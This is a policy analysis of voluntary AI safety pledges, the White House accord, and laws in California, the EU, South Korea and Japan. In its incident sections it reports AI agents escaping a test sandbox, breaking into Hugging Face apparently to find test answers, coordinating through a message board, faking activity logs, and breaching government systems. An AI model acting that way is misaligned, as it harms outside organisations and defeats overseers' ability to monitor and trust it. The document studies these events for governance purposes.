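Developers weakened their most demanding promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Anthropic's February 2026 change is one example. OpenAI's current framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. Zhu similarly found that three-quarters of material changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment.

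One reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board". This may overstate Anthropic's responsibility, since OpenAI's framework had also made allowances for competitors' behaviour. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded more broadly from the index that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

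It is debatable whether these companies broke their Seoul promises. The Seoul text let each company decide which risks were intolerable, and no government had the power to approve later revisions. A developer could therefore publish a framework on time, raise its threshold or make its response conditional two years later, and still argue that it had kept its word. But a company that no longer intends to stop when it cannot control a risk has abandoned the main point of the promise, even if its framework now allows it to continue.

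### What the Hiroshima reports obtained

The G7's Hiroshima Process asks companies for information and lets them choose their own safety measures. In February 2025 it launched a voluntary questionnaire on seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident management. The OECD, an international organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers in full.

Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind submitted substantive reports. Meta, xAI and Mistral did not, although all three are based in G7 countries. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also submitted nothing, but they are Chinese and so outside the group the process mainly addresses.

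Because different companies answer the same questions, outsiders can compare the reports more easily than safety frameworks. However, the companies describe their own practices, and the process obtained the least information from those the public knew least about. The three that reported were already the most open about safety, and they ranked highest of the nine companies in the index for sharing information in general.

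Anthropic has asked the Japanese government to accept Hiroshima reports in place of some legal filings. This would save work for companies that already report. It would have a larger effect on Meta or xAI, if the Japanese law covered them and its penalties were enough to make them comply.

### The White House accord of 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments, did not sign.

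Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

1. **Internal controls** monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. **An internal team** checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
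3. **An independent external auditor** or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord followed several incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had reached systems outside their test environments, so the companies had a reason to tighten their controls even without an accord. On the day the companies signed, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before one of its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* covers both that report and Trump's praise for the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

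Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no penalty and assigned no agency to enforce it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as "a start". Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to make the measures law, but an AI bill failed to advance in the Senate the same day.

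The September text gave no dates. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that a White House task force on AI held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter. The task force had 120 days, until about mid-February, to advise on how the government should handle AI, and it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models.

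On December 3 the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
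| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether the company is keeping the accord |

The promise about the board is the weakest. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January, so a company that tried and failed to arrange a meeting would not have broken the promise. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

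Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), wrote that the meeting added "heft" to the accord. The meeting did make any failure to deliver easier to see, but as of early December the companies had delivered little beyond the timetable. None of the five items was due yet, and there was no public record of any signatory naming an auditor under the accord.

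The promises would also require very different amounts of change. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety teams, but the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful one at xAI, so the same promise could matter much more there. An external auditor might change practice at nearly all the signatories. The index's reviewers found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations and that DeepMind had no formal audit. But an auditor whom the company chooses and pays could examine paperwork, find that the right procedures exist, and never test a model.

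### Rankings and missing reports

No regulator enforces these promises, so the main pressure on companies to keep them comes from the public. For the Future of Life Institute's index, a panel of seven AI researchers and governance experts grades each company in six areas, using published material and companies' survey answers. The institute then averages the grades. The July 2026 edition used evidence up to June 3.

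| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | F |

Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta's grade improved, and four companies' grades fell. The two editions aren't perfectly comparable, because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and grades could have fallen further without the public attention. Even so, the results are poor evidence that rankings push companies to compete on safety, which should tend to raise grades.

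The grades also partly reflect the institute's own priorities. One indicator is whether a company's staff or leaders endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company can lose marks on both without having done anything unsafe.

The index has been more successful at getting information. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced that five leading companies had answered the survey for the first time. Five companies also answered for the July edition: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Some answers were unflattering. OpenAI reported that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents, although California law had required such reports since January. It also disclosed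 that a model had been in broad use inside the company for a period before outsiders finished testing it.

Criticizing a developer for a specific omission seems to work better than giving it a low grade. In March 2025, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model report. Critics pointed out that Google had promised to publish such reports, and Google published one about three weeks later. Google had said it would publish a report once the model was generally available, so the criticism probably affected the timing more than the decision to publish. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, also without a report. Safety researchers at competing companies objected publicly, and xAI published a report in August.

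In both cases the missing document was easy to notice and easy to supply. The criticism did not delay either release, and people were already using the models when the reports came out. Critics also said Google's first report lacked detail. Public pressure can probably get a company to publish an overdue report, but it is less likely to get a company to run a test it has skipped, since outsiders would first have to discover the omission.

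### Which promises developers kept

The record varies widely between promises, even when the same companies made them:

| Promise | How clear and when due | Cost of keeping it | Who can check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do (2023) | Clear, at release | Very low, and useful for marketing | Anyone | All 16 companies by the end of 2024 |
| Publish a safety framework (2024) | Clear, by February 2025 | Low | Anyone | Ten of the 16 original signatories, one of them late |
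| Report safety evaluations (2023) | Fairly clear, at release | Moderate, and may reveal problems | Anyone | Five of 16 by the end of 2024 |
| Protect model weights (2023) | Fairly clear, no date | High | Mostly insiders | Public evidence of some measures at five or six of 16 |
| Stop if a risk is too great (2024) | Each company sets the threshold | Potentially very high | Mostly insiders | Four leading developers weakened their pledges |

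Whether developers keep a promise that carries no penalty seems to depend mostly on how much keeping it costs them. The same document often contained both a promise to describe safety measures and a promise to stop if those measures were inadequate. Developers mostly kept the first, which required a few people to write and update a document. They weakened the second as competition made delays more expensive. Comparing promises made by the same developer is better than comparing strong and weak companies, because the developer's staff, culture and public reputation were the same for both promises.

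Developers were more likely to keep promises that outsiders could easily check, but they did not keep all of them. More than three times as many companies described their models' capabilities as published their safety evaluations. Anyone can check whether a company has done either, but describing capabilities also helps sell the product. Mistral went more than two years without publishing its framework, although anyone could see that it was missing.

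A deadline probably helps most when a company is willing to act but has no reason to act soon. The cluster of frameworks before the summit in France supports this. Meta has promised, without a deadline, to publish a specification of how its models should behave. It had not done so for its Muse Spark model when the index's reviewers gathered their evidence, but without a deadline it is too early to call the promise broken. Companies may also set deadlines mainly for promises they find easy, so the difference in results between promises with and without deadlines does not show how much a deadline would help with a hard one.

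These results suggest that most developers would probably submit the filings required by Article 32 of South Korea's law if the ministry made clear that their models were covered, because the filings are fairly specific, have a deadline and require little of a large developer. But the filings are not public, so critics could not press a company that failed to submit one. Japan's duty to cooperate has no clear standard or general deadline, which makes it closer to the promises that developers could interpret as they liked.

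The accord should provide a better test in January 2027. Most signatories will probably have announced an auditor by then, since hiring one is a clear, affordable task with a deadline. It would mean more if they also let the auditor test unreleased models and publish the results. If a company delayed a profitable release because its auditor found a problem, that would be the strongest evidence that an unenforced promise can change frontier safety.

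## Whether weak laws, stricter laws or accidents explain what changed

If a frontier developer becomes more careful, the South Korean and Japanese laws are only two of the possible reasons. The same companies face stricter laws in California and the European Union, and New York and Illinois will add their own in January 2027. In mid-2026, AI agents from several developers also got into other organisations' computer systems, which gave the companies a reason to change even where no law required it.

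### The stricter laws

The EU's heaviest duties for general-purpose AI apply to models that could pose risks to society as a whole. According to 김, developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and related facilities from cyberattacks. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until August 2, 2026. The Commission can now also evaluate models itself and restrict their sale, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, 2026).

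Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. South Korea's Article 32 comes close because it requires developers to identify and assess risks, but it leaves the details of testing to non-binding guidelines.

California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. A large developer must update its safety framework every year and publish a report on each frontier model before the model's release, according to a summary from Brookings, a Washington think tank. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

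Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. Another analysis for the California Legislature lists the changes, which included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limiting some kinds of reportable incident to cases where harm occurred.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts New York's maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Neither law was in force in 2026, so they could have had an effect that year only if developers prepared for them early.

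| Law | Main duties of a large frontier developer | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce risks, secure models, report incidents | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish model reports, report incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
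| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report incidents | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Assess and reduce risks, manage incidents, file the results | 24 hours, under non-binding guidelines | 30 million won (about $20,000), if the developer ignores an order |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | Cooperate with government measures | None | None |

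### How SB 53 makes a company's own policy binding

SB 53 is the closest test of what a disclosure law with a small fine can do, because it requires developers to follow their own written policies. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer does not comply with its own framework. A developer also breaks the law if it makes a misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

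Before 2026, a developer that ignored its framework mainly risked criticism, but now it also risks a lawsuit. It can still rewrite the framework, and even withdraw promises, without penalty if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also gives developers a reason to write vague promises, since it is easier to prove that they broke specific ones.

The first public dispute over these rules began in February 2026. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the company's first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework. The Midas Project said the framework therefore required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving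 its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if the model could also work independently over long periods. Its tests and its internal safety advisory group had found no such ability. The company accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the wording in the safety report published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

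Under SB 53, breaking a promise in its framework could now cost OpenAI millions of dollars, but there is no sign that the law changed the release. OpenAI explained its reading of the framework when it released the model, and defended that reading when critics objected. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there is no public record of a penalty since. Until a court rules on a case like this, a developer can lower its legal risk by interpreting unclear wording in its framework in its own favour.

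Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company can "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of its choice and change it as needed. If OpenAI did break the law, it failed to meet a very easy requirement despite facing a fine 50 times South Korea's.

### Before and after SB 53

There is little evidence that SB 53 improved what developers publish. Zhu's comparison comes closest to a before-and-after study, and on its stricter test, companies did not explain a larger share of their framework changes after the law took effect. Google and xAI each released a model without a report in 2025, when no law required one. OpenAI published a report with GPT-5.3-Codex in 2026, but it had been publishing such reports for years.

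There is also little sign that the duty to report incidents led companies to change their procedures quickly. About five months after the duty began, OpenAI still had no written policy on notifying outside bodies.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at a hearing on August 10 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Some of this uncertainty comes from the law's design, because developers send their summaries of internal risks to the state in confidence.

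Supporters of SB 53 would say it needs more time. A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The state trusts developers to design their own safety measures and checks what they report. Some of the people behind the report have since joined organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports. Even so, *Trust but Verify* argues that California still has to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

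The state's firmest action so far concerns OpenAI's attack on the company Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation by early September and served a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). It is unclear how much SB 53 contributed to this. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico, mentions consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law. It also describes a binding 2025 agreement in which OpenAI made security commitments to the state in return for approval of its restructuring.

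Alabama also subpoenaed OpenAI, under its law on deceptive trade practices (Alabama Attorney General, *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, 2026). A state can evidently demand answers from a frontier developer without using a frontier AI law.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In June and July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks switched off. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how they found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected this environment to outside software libraries, moved through OpenAI's research network and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test.

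Investigators from two outside AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and 700 had joined the attack. Some had also faked parts of their activity logs.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this, according to the state office that receives the reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". According to KQED, it fell short because nobody was hurt and because the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

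The second reason is debatable, because SB 53's rule on models that deceive their developers excludes only tests designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so faked logs might fall under the rule if they also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But the state has not taken this view, and developers have little reason to interpret the rule more strictly than the regulator does.

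State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his tougher 2024 bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have covered the attack. He has an interest in defending that bill, but it would at least have required annual outside audits, which might have found weaknesses in the test environment earlier.

### Who heard about the incidents, and when

OpenAI told law enforcement and other authorities about the Hugging Face attack. But Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, days before OpenAI publicly explained its part, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret. Cases in which the victim noticed nothing are a better test of whether developers volunteer bad news.

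| Incident | When it happened | When a government or the public heard |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents hijacked a German website | May 2026 | Reuters later linked it to OpenAI, which had not disclosed it |
| An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal | June 19 | OpenAI emailed the Australian agency on September 10 |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | July | OpenAI had contacted authorities by late July |
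| An Anthropic model submitted 20 US visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Anthropic told the State Department on October 8 |

The Australian case has the clearest timeline, because the government released almost 100 pages of messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian body, it hacked into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, but didn't contact the agency until 29 days later, 83 days after the breach. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

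Australia had no AI law that required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. If the laws in New York, California or South Korea had required a report, OpenAI would have missed the deadline in all three, even counting only from August 12. But the breach might not have been serious enough to count as an incident under those laws. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*). On September 29 the company apologised and accepted that it should have told the government sooner (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

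The government was slow as well. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the matter nine days after OpenAI sent the email. A law without fines could have shortened this part of the delay by specifying which office companies should contact and requiring someone there to watch for reports. South Korea's act at least names the ministry that developers should notify.

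Anthropic was quicker to report once it knew. It discovered its incidents in late September and told the State Department about the visa applications within roughly two weeks, although one of them dated from May. None of the applications had gone through. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the White House task force on AI then announced that all AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately. The task force called this "not optional" but named no penalty or means of enforcement. Anthropic's notice came before this announcement, so the announcement cannot have prompted it. The White House accord of September 29 may have prompted it, as may the anger in Australia.

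The EU's reporting duty was already in force when OpenAI's agents hijacked the German website. It is unclear whether the duty applied, because a hijacked website may not be a serious incident under EU law, and the rules mainly cover models that companies have put on the market. But the case shows that a developer subject to a law with large fines can still leave it to a journalist to disclose an incident in Europe.

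Neither South Korea nor Japan appears to have received a notice about any of these incidents. 김's November overview covers OpenAI's notice to Australia and South Korea's Article 32, but mentions no notice to South Korea. The lack of notices isn't evidence that a developer broke either country's law. Japan doesn't require incident reports, the Korean government believed in January that Article 32 covered no existing model, and no agent is known to have entered a Korean or Japanese system.

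Australia had no AI law but still received notice, though late, because an agent had entered an Australian system. Which governments developers notified seems to have depended mostly on whose computers the agents reached.

### What changed after the incidents

Soon after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's security team searched billions of past evaluation and training runs for other incidents and found the Medicare breach. OpenAI also let METR and Redwood investigate, but they could examine only 18 days of activity, even though the company had detected irregularities in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem.

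By late August, OpenAI had also paused some internal work on Astra, an unreleased model, until the company had stronger security controls. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra had reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold, at which the company thought the model might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. In July, OpenAI had paused another unreleased model that escaped its test environment and posted to the software site GitHub.

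No law required OpenAI to pause at that level of danger. The EU's power to fine developers, which it had gained earlier in August, may have made OpenAI more cautious. SB 53 may also have contributed indirectly. If OpenAI's framework called for stronger controls at the critical level, the law required the company to follow it or to revise it and publish its reasons. But a developer whose models had just attacked another company had an obvious reason to stop work on a model that might be better at such attacks. The pause is therefore stronger evidence that accidents affect developers than that laws do.

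The pause also shows that competition does not always keep a developer from slowing down. OpenAI accepted some delay to an important model while its competitors kept working. But the pause covered only part of the work, and OpenAI decided for itself when to end it.

Anthropic responded to its own incidents in a similar way. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, it announced that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The incidents almost certainly prompted this change in how Anthropic tests its models.

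Governments reacted to the same events. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) links the governor's September order to alarm over rogue AI. The US Federal Trade Commission was also reportedly investigating several developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). By the autumn, the incidents and the threat of new rules were pushing developers in the same direction, which makes their effects harder to separate.

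### What is left for South Korea and Japan to explain

Comparing the dates narrows down the possible causes:

| Change | Date | New legal pressure around that time | Most likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish their first safety frameworks | February 2025 | None of the laws compared here applied to frontier models yet | The deadline they accepted in Seoul |
| Anthropic adopts SB 53's wording in a compliance document | Around January 2026 | SB 53 and the Korean act | SB 53 |
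| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | February 2026 | SB 53 and the Korean act | Competition |
| Anthropic registers a Korean representative | By August 7, 2026 | Korean act | Korean act |
| OpenAI searches past runs for incidents | By August 12, 2026 | EU power to fine | Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI pauses some work on Astra | By late August 2026 | EU power to fine | Astra's abilities and the Hugging Face attack |
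| Anthropic cuts off internet access in evaluations | By October 9, 2026 | White House accord | Its own incidents |

The changes to how developers test and build models came after accidents, while those most clearly due to laws were in documents and registrations. In most of these cases, the timing and the content of the change point to the same cause. The content matters because timing alone can mislead, since a company may prepare for a law long before it takes effect or finish the work long afterwards. Cutting off internet access, for example, addresses how Anthropic's models reached government websites, and neither Korean nor Japanese law requires or recommends it.

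Duties that exist only in South Korea or Japan offer a second way to separate the causes, because neither California nor the EU can explain why a developer fulfils them:

- **Reporting a representative to the Korean ministry:** Anthropic had done this by August, while Google and OpenAI had started but not finished. The EU requires representatives too, but that would not lead a company to register one in Seoul.
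- **Filing Article 32 results with the Korean ministry and reporting incidents to it within 24 hours:** there is no public record of a frontier developer doing either.
- **Keeping risk assessors independent of the development, business and marketing teams:** this is in the Korean guidelines. No developer is known to have reorganised its staff because of them.
- **Cooperating with the Japanese government's measures:** some companies did not cooperate with official inquiries.

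The Korean act therefore accounts for Anthropic's registration and for the steps that Google and OpenAI had taken toward theirs. It may also have led to some labels and notices for Korean users, though the EU's act has labelling requirements too. No known change in dangerous-capability testing, weight security or release decisions requires the Korean act as an explanation. Japan's act is not known to have changed anything at a frontier developer.

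Some effects could have gone unnoticed. Article 32 filings are not public, and a list of changes would not include a safeguard that a company kept because of either law.

Giving the stricter law all the credit is also a problem when two laws require the same thing. Suppose a developer assesses the risks of a new model, and both California and South Korea require it to. The Korean duty adds nothing while the Californian one is in force, but it could matter if California repealed its law or a court struck it down. South Korea would then need to be willing to enforce Article 32 against a foreign developer, which it has not yet tried to do.

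## Whether government purchasing and the courts give weak duties force

A government can pressure AI companies without fining them. It can refuse to buy from companies that ignore its guidance, and its courts can use that guidance to decide whether a company was careful enough.

A purchasing rule makes guidance a condition of sale. The government tells its officials what to require of suppliers, the officials put those requirements into the tender, and the winning bidder agrees to them in the contract. No company has to bid, but if a supplier breaks the contract, the ministry can claim damages or switch suppliers without the corrective orders that the Korean act requires before most fines.

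### Japan's checklist for suppliers

Japan has the more detailed rule. The government approved version 2.0 of the Digital Agency's *The Guideline for Japanese Government’s Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2026) on June 12, and most of it took effect on September 1. Ministries must follow it. It does not apply directly to suppliers, but under the full Japanese text, officials are to secure compliance through tenders, contracts and supervision of contractors.

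An official who plans a new system first assesses how risky the use is. The risk depends on whether a mistake could seriously affect people's rights, safety or property, whether the general public will use the system, and whether an official checks the output before anyone acts on it. A system that answers emails without anyone reading the replies first counts as high-risk. The ministry's chief AI officer makes the final decision and reports likely high-risk cases to a board that can advise the ministry but has no veto. Japan's AI Safety Institute takes part in the board.

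The official then writes the tender with the help of a checklist of 33 requirements. Twenty apply in principle to every purchase, seven apply only in certain circumstances, and six can earn a bidder extra points. These come closest to frontier safety:

| What the supplier must do | When it applies | Evidence a bidder could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Declare that it understands and acts on the common principles of the AI Guidelines for Business | In principle always | A completed checklist |
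| Have a team and procedures for incidents within its responsibility | In principle always | Internal rules |
| Limit harmful output, such as help with terrorism or crime | In principle always | An explanation of how the system refuses requests that could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |
| Make the development process verifiable | In principle always | Technical documents such as system cards |
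| Contain incidents and recover quickly | If the system has to be highly reliable | A way to switch to another model, or an isolated control interface |

The first requirement is the clearest example of how guidance can gain force. The AI Guidelines for Business are voluntary, but a company that wants to sell to a ministry may have to declare that it follows their principles.

However, officials can relax the requirements. They may not need every requirement for a trial, and they can drop the one on harmful output for a tool that only searches internal documents. The listed forms of evidence are only examples, so bidders can propose their own. The guideline does not cover systems that handle state secrets or sensitive information about national security and public order, where a dangerous model could do particular damage.

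A frontier developer that already publishes system cards and trains its models to refuse requests for help with weapons could meet most of these requirements with little new work. The checklist does not cover what a model could do if someone removed its safeguards, and it sets no level of danger at which a developer should withhold the model. It suggests hiding the word probabilities that attackers can use to copy a model, but does not require the developer to protect the weights.

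The frontier developer may not be the bidder, because ministries mostly hire contractors to build their systems, and a contractor can use a model that another company trained. Under the government's security certification scheme, a cloud company can register its AI platform without registering each model on it. The guideline's contract checklist also allows for a supplier being unable to guarantee results that depend on the underlying model, and suggests that the contract require technical support instead. The contractual duties can therefore be weakest for the part of the system that the developer built.

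Officials must check major model updates for output quality, bias, security and cost before offering them to users. If a new model failed these checks, the ministry could keep its staff on the old one, but the developer could still release the new model to everyone else.

The AI Promotion Act contributed little to these rules. The first edition of the guideline already included checklists for tenders and contracts when it came out on May 27, 2025, the day before parliament passed the act. The second edition, though, takes account of the guidelines the government issued under the act.

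### South Korea's two preferences

Article 35 of the Korean act requires government agencies to give priority to high-impact AI products that have undergone an assessment of their effect on fundamental rights, as Shin & Kim explain. Article 16 requires agencies to give priority consideration to AI products in general. The National Assembly added this preference in December 2025 so that public purchasing would help the AI industry grow, according to Asia Business Daily.

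A draft decree from May 2026 set out which products would qualify for the general preference. Shin & Kim report that a product would qualify if the Korea Artificial Intelligence Promotion Association confirmed that it uses AI, or if the science ministry designated it. Digital Today adds that another body would carry out a technical review before the association confirmed a product. The government approved the revised decree on July 14, a week before the amended law was due to take effect, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026).

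A frontier developer would therefore qualify for the general preference by showing only that its product uses AI. For the preference under Article 35, someone would have to assess how a particular product affects fundamental rights. If a Korean company had built that product on a foreign model, the company would probably do the assessment, perhaps with documents from the model's developer. Neither preference depends on whether the developer has tested for dangerous capabilities or filed results under Article 32.

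The general preference could weaken officials' interest in safety. Asia Business Daily reports that the act protects them from liability for losses from buying or using AI products unless they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. This makes it easier for cautious officials to try a new product, but gives them less reason to demand evidence that it is safe.

### What a government contract is worth

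The value of government contracts limits what a ministry can demand. If one developer supplied all the models for the Japanese government's AI service for 180,000 employees, at $20 per person a month, the contract would bring in about $43 million a year, more than 2,000 times South Korea's maximum fine.

For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, however, $43 million is less than 0.1 percent of that revenue, or about eight hours' worth. If half of the $43 million were profit, the developer could justify spending about $22 million a year to keep the contract. That would pay for 54 safety engineers at $400,000 each, but it would not justify delaying a new model by two days if each day of delay cost $14 million.

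These prices and profits are assumptions, and the value to any one developer is probably lower. The Japanese guideline warns ministries against relying on a single family of models and requires systems they can move to another supplier. Bidders can earn extra points for offering a choice of models. These provisions strengthen a ministry's threat to leave a supplier but reduce how much each supplier would lose.

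Government demand for AI could grow. A Digital Agency survey found that about 90 percent of Japanese government agencies were using generative AI by September 2025, according to MLex's *Japan foresees widespread government GenAI use by 2027*. But some of the demand will go to domestic companies. In July 2026, South Korea gave all national and local officials access to a trial version of an AI legal assistant that uses Korean foundation models, Shin & Kim report. Officials built it in about a month on an existing government platform. The more such tools a government can build with domestic models, the less a foreign developer has to gain by meeting its conditions.

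The contracts most likely affect how suppliers handle data. The Japanese contract checklist covers whether a supplier may train models on what officials type and how it stores that information. Such terms protect the ministry, but they do not make the model less capable of helping with a cyberattack. A developer that added a test for dangerous capabilities because a tender required it would be better evidence of an effect on frontier safety, but the Japanese guideline and the published accounts of the Korean decree contain no such example.

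### Buyers who want fewer limits and buyers who fear losing access

A government can also use its purchasing power to weaken safeguards. In early 2026, the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened both its contract with the department and its business with defence contractors, and Anthropic went to court.

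The dispute was about how a customer could use a model, not how Anthropic tested it, but it shows that a powerful buyer may see a developer's limits as a defect in the product. Anthropic risked a contract worth up to $200 million to keep two limits it considered important. A developer that cared as much about its release schedule would probably not change that schedule for a smaller Japanese or Korean contract.

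Smaller countries also have to worry about losing access to the best models. After the US export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026, the Korean official Ha Jung-woo warned that unequal access "could cause gaps in national capabilities", Nam reports. Ha wanted South Korea to keep developing its own frontier models. But the government's project to build them faced doubts about whether its models could compete with the leading ones, and Ha called for a review.

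The threat in that case came from Washington, so being lenient with Anthropic would not have removed it. Dependence still weakens a government's position as a buyer. A ministry that threatens to stop using a model has to be willing to do without it. Japan wants its organisations to use frontier models to find weaknesses in their own computer systems before attackers do, and if only one or two foreign developers offer a good enough model, refusing to buy could leave those systems less secure.

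A government might respond by building alternatives, as Ha proposes and as Japan's rules on switching suppliers encourage. This would make its demands more credible only once the alternatives were good enough to use.

### Guidance as evidence of reasonable care

Courts could make unsafe practices far more expensive than the Korean fine does. The article titles KLRI lists for the Korean act don't mention compensation for victims, and the Japanese act doesn't provide any. Victims would have to rely on general law. Article 750 of South Korea's Civil Act and Article 709 of Japan's Civil Code both let people claim compensation for harm caused by negligence.

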